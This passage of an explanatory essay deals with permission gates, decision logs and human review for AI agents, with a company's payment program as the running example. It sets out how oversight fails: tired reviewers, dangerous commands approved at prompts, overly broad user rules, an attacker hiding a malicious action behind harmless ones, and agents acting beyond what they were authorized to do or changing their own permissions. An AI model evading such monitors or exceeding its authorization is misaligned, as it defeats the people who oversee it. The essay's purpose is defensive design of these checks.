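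In the terms used for the payment program, that is a validity window, a limit on place, and escalation or refusal when either limit is reached. For example, a commander might allow a weapon to search for radar stations within a given valley for 20 minutes. If the time ran out or the weapon left the valley, it would have to stop or ask for further permission. The weapon can check both conditions with a clock and a position sensor, if the enemy hasn't jammed the satellite signal that supplies the position.

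The directive sets no maximum time or area. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every target. Officials check compliance through testing and, for many autonomous weapons, through senior reviews before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them in an urgent military need. The department can change the directive because it is department policy, not an act of Congress.

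In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for AI agents. It advises organizations to decide in advance which tools and data an agent may use, and to require a person's approval at important points, including before actions that can't be undone. It also recommends testing agents before release and monitoring them afterward.

The framework is the closest of these four instruments to a decision frame, because it treats limits on an agent's actions as a matter of design. It is also the only one that is not binding, so a company can ignore it without penalty, although ordinary law still applies to whatever the company's agent does.

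### Why trading could do this first

A program can check a stock order because the order names a security, a quantity and usually a price. The loss that regulators fear is an amount of money, so the limit, the action and the harm can all use the same unit. Hiring has no such common unit. An employer can cap the number of rejections a program sends each day, but that number is almost no guide to whether the rejections are fair.

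Orders also have to leave a firm through a small number of connections to exchanges, so those connections are an obvious place for the gate. The Knight case shows that the gate has to be the last step before orders leave, because Knight checked orders at three earlier stages and the fault arose after all of them.

The EU trading regulation requires hard blocks only for numerical rules. Firms must block any order that breaches price or volume limits before it reaches the exchange. Market manipulation is also illegal, but it depends on patterns and often on intent, so the European Commission requires the same firms to monitor their orders with a surveillance system that can raise alerts by the start of the next trading day, which staff then investigate.

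Regulators also had a strong reason to act because a faulty trading program harms people who never agreed to use it. In 37 stocks, Knight's accidental trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved over 10%, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. A company that pays a false invoice mostly hurts itself, which may be why no comparable rule covers the payment program.

A hard numerical limit is safe to impose only if the program also has the right facts, which Robodebt lacked. A broker can read the size of an order from the order itself, and it learns of its own trades from the exchange. The payment program's payments can also pass through a single point, and it can get amounts and daily totals in a similar way. For limits on these, the company could copy the brokers' controls almost directly, including a yearly test in which somebody tries to send a payment that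 the gate should refuse. Checking whether goods arrived in good order is more like the hiring problem, and no trading rule offers a model for it.

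## What do explicit frames add to human oversight?

A company can have someone check every payment the program proposes, or have someone approve the frame before launch and then handle only the payments that the gate escalates. The payment program mixes the two, since a manager sees only payments above €5,000. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight leaves the choice open.

A manager who checks one payment has the invoice in view and decides whether this €4,500 should go to Alder today, while a finance director who approves the frame decides whether the program may ever pay €4,500 without anyone checking it. The director's decision covers thousands of payments, so a mistake in it costs more, but the director can also spend a day on it.

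### How closely people supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

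Anthropic's own model, Claude, made all these classifications. Manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds. Nearly half of the calls were software work, where people can often test a change or restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible calls would be much higher in a payments department.

The study also covers sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and advises governments not to require approval of every action. That interpretation seems fair,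 though experienced users may interrupt more just because their tasks are harder, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run unattended.

### 5,000 hours or 40

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight hours each. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible and people review only those, the 800 reviews would take 40 hours, which five people can do in a day.

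We get 40 hours by assuming that irreversible actions are labelled correctly. Nobody reviews an irreversible action that is mislabelled as reversible, and each reversible action mislabelled as irreversible wastes three minutes of review. Reversible actions are 124 times as common here, so even a low error rate among them adds many reviews.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a language model that screens an agent's actions. The model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A faster, stricter first stage missed 6.6% of the unauthorized actions and flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The model looks for unauthorized actions rather than irreversible ones, but its error rates show how much it matters to label actions correctly.

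| Quality of the labels | Irreversible actions nobody reviews | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 800 | 40 |
| Misses 17%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 136 | 1,061 | 53 |
| Misses 6.6%, wrongly flags 8.5% | 53 | 9,179 | 459 |

A frame that lists how long each action can be undone should label familiar tools more reliably than a model inferring the label from context. It will still miss losses that build up over several reversible steps unless it also has rules for those. For the payment program, the label saves reviewers almost no work because every released payment is irreversible, so the company has to choose which payments to review by amount or supplier instead.

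### What reviewers miss

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch problems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

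An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. The blogger Willison accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. If the testers are typical, the 5,000 hours of review would stop about one dangerous action in seven.

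Approval prompts often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

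Reviewers may also trust the machine over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

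Other experiments found weaker effects. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice in 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the effects were weakest among experts doing their real work.

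People also seem less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people that found this effect. A manager should therefore be able to reject a payment as quickly as approve it.

### When more review makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first $C$ reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

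$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With $C = 25$, the chance is 70% at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the gate escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions lowered that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when judging the riskier actions.

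An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. These results come from simulations, and the benefit of escalating less depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but even at the start they performed far worse than Turan's perfect reviewer. Turan's argument supports escalating fewer payments only if the gate can handle the rest well.

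### Reviewing the frame before launch

People seem to think harder about larger proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach.

Plan review can also become a habit. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans or otherwise cut the review short, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. The researchers then built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and decisions in separate, editable parts. Sixteen developers who tried it reported more control but took longer.

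An agent can also depart from an approved plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers check the plan instead of the finished code, assuming the agent followed it. With a frame, developers don't need to make that assumption, as long as every action passes through the gate.

Suppose the accounts department wants to raise the threshold for a manager's approval from €5,000 to €8,000. The finance director can first read the change, which is a single number in `needs-approval`. Reading it shows what the rule covers, but not how often it will matter.

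For that, the director can replay past payments through the new rules. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that does this for access to cloud resources:

1. It collects the access attempts logged in the last 90 days.
2. It evaluates them under the current rules, so that changes somebody made earlier in the period don't distort the comparison.
3. It evaluates them again under the proposed rules.
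4. It lists every attempt whose result differs.

For the payment program, the list might contain 31 payments that needed a manager's approval under the old threshold but would now go through without it. If managers had refused three of them, the director would have a good reason to keep the old threshold.

A replay covers only what the program proposed in the past. A fraudster who learns of the new threshold may send invoices for €7,900, and no such invoice is in the records. Comparing the two versions with a solver covers every possible request. AWS's tool would report the new version as "more permissive", and its developers have proved that it translates policies into logic correctly. But it wouldn't show that managers had refused three of the affected payments, so the director needs both checks.

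The director can also write boundary cases and their correct results without reading any code. In the cases below, the threshold is still €5,000 and everything not mentioned is in order.

| Case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Payment of exactly €5,000 | Allow |
| Payment of €5,000.01 without approval | Escalate |
| Bank details changed 71 hours and 59 minutes ago | Block |
| Payment brings the day's total to exactly €50,000 | Allow |
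| The day's total is missing from the request | Block |

The last case would expose the fault in Cedar's handling of missing data, which no amount of reading the rule would reveal.

### A record that lets an outsider repeat the verdict

After launch, an auditor may want to know why the gate treated a payment as it did. A log entry that contains only "escalated" is no help. Fatmi calls a decision record complete if someone can use it to evaluate the action again, and check that nobody has altered the record, without access to the agent or any live system. For a payment of €5,500, part of such a record might look like this:

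```
{
  "decision_id": "2026-12-04-0317",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:20:00Z",
  "rules_version": "payments-14",
  "action": { "pay": "alder", "invoice": 118,
              "cents": 550000 },
  "facts": { "supplierApproved": true,
             "paidToday": 4400000,
             "detailsChanged": "2026-09-02T08:11:00Z",
             "managerApproved": false },
  "verdict": "escalate",
  "reason": "needs-approval",
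  "previous_hash": "9f2c..."
}
```

The auditor loads version 14 of the rules, enters the action and the facts, and also gets "escalate". A full record would also include the invoice's approval date, the account balance and every other fact the rules use. The manager's later decision would have its own record, linked to this one.

Existing tools store much of this. The log format in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* includes a decision identifier, the revision of the rules, the input, the result, the requester and the time. An outsider also has to know that the facts came from the right source. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the institutions that supply the facts sign them, and the auditor checks the signatures before evaluating the rules again.

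The last field protects the log against later changes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if the text does. Each hash $h_i$ covers the current record $r_i$ and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(r_i,\ h_{i-1}).$$

If someone alters record 100, its hash and every later hash change. A company that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

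If a language model contributed to the verdict, running it again may produce a different answer. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) therefore stores the model's responses and reuses them during a replay. The auditor also has to choose which rules to apply. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a decision under the rules of its time from running the same inputs through today's system. Reconstruction can establish whether a payment in May was permitted in May, while running the inputs again can establish whether the gate would allow it now.

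Reaching the same verdict in a replay doesn't confirm the facts behind it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes the result of a replay as internal consistency, and a record could be perfectly consistent even if a clerk had entered the wrong date for the change of bank details. Missing facts can also mislead an auditor. In one test by Pang and colleagues, a check that compared only the recorded steps classified all 40 tool failures missing from the record as harmless. Another test included 90 cases that the evidence couldn't settle, and the same kind of check identified none of them as unsettled. Adding the conditions of the replay, such as the state of each tool, raised the number identified to 60, and adding verification results raised it to 90.

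### When people write their own rules

The best evidence against frames comes from an experiment with people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

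The first group approved every action. The second saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged. People in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
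| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules did worst, although only its difference from the first group remained reliable after correction for multiple tests. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. People in this group felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

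Yan can't explain why this group approved more. Part of the reason may be that people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so only the more permissive people answered them. The categories were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, but just 10 of 35 people chose it. Later recruits all went into the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

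The experiment suggests that a frame adds little protection when most of its rules require a person to decide. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without human input. The gate also enforces the payment program's daily limit without relying on a manager who may be tired.

Fatigue can also lead users to write overly broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many such rules set almost no limit. For example, some allow any Python program to run, and a Python program can do nearly anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A broad rule added to stop the prompts is technically a frame, but nobody who read it would approve it.

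Long lists of rules are hard to review even when each rule is sensible. Fatmi's test gate held 256 policies. Reading them at two minutes each would take about eight and a half hours, and they form 32,640 pairs that might conflict. Deny-overrides and a solver both make the list easier to check, but neither identifies rules the company no longer needs, so each rule should have an owner and a date for its next review.

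### Who may change the frame?

The program must not be able to loosen its own limits. Anthropic lists an agent changing its own permission settings among the actions that Claude Code's automated check blocks by default. Administrators can also add prohibitions that apply even when a user asks for the action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person.

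Ghanem argues that three functions should stay with people even where machines check each other well: deciding what the rules should require, answering for the results, and stopping the system as a last resort. For the payment program, the accounts department could propose changes while the finance director and a second person approve them. The program may draft a change too, but neither it nor the staff who want faster payments should make the final decision. Anyone in the department should be able to lower a limit or stop all payments.

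Unlike a rule change, an override permits one action and leaves the rule in force. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes blocking a consequential action until the claims that justify it are established, unless an expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk. Suppose a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and the supplier will stop deliveries tonight unless it gets paid. A manager could release the payment early after calling the supplier on a number already on file. The log should contain the exact payment, the rule, the manager's name, the reason, the phone check and, later, the payment's outcome.

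*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes industry systems that similarly let an agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Such records also help the company improve its rules. If managers have released 40 payments to one supplier early and all 40 were genuine, a narrower rule for that supplier may be justified. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules from repeated approvals. But the software would propose the same rule if managers had approved all 40 payments without checking them. Accepting it would then turn careless approvals into a permanent permission, so someone should check a few of the payments first.

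### Does a frame give false assurance?

A frame covers only the harms that somebody thought to name. Suppose an employee keeps ordering unneeded printer paper from a relative's company. The supplier is on the approved list, each invoice matches an order, and each payment is below €5,000. The gate allows every payment, and the monthly report shows perfect compliance. A manager who looked at each payment might have questioned the amount of paper, but with the frame in place, no manager does. In Yan's experiment, people felt in control while their rules blocked less, which suggests that the report could reassure the company even as it loses money.

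Defenders of frames can reply that a written frame makes the omission visible. An auditor can read the frame, see that no rule covers conflicts of interest, and ask for one. When a manager approves payments one by one, nobody can tell which problems the manager looks for, and these may change during the day. Good tools can also report their own gaps. For example, Google Cloud's simulator lists the permissions it couldn't simulate and marks a result as unknown when it lacks information.

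A written omission is easier to find, but someone still has to know what to look for. Default deny blocks actions that nobody named, such as changing bank details, but it allows the printer paper purchase because the frame permits paying an approved supplier.

A company can look for such harms by checking a random sample of the actions the gate allowed. At 100,000 actions a day, reviewing 200 of them takes ten hours. If one action in 1,000 involves a problem that no rule names, the chance that at least one appears among the 2,800 actions sampled over two weeks is

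$$1 - 0.999^{2800} \approx 94\%.$$

That is the chance that the sample includes it, and the reviewer still has to recognize it. If reviewers, like Anthropic's testers, noticed only 13.6% of the problems in front of them, the chance of finding one would fall to about 32%.

Sampling also keeps reviewers in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who rarely do a task become worse at stepping in when the machine fails. Staff who see only escalated payments would face the hardest cases with little sense of what an ordinary payment looks like. The paper recommends training people to notice fatigue and rotating them through the work. In the accounts department, the clerk who samples payments one week could handle escalations the next.
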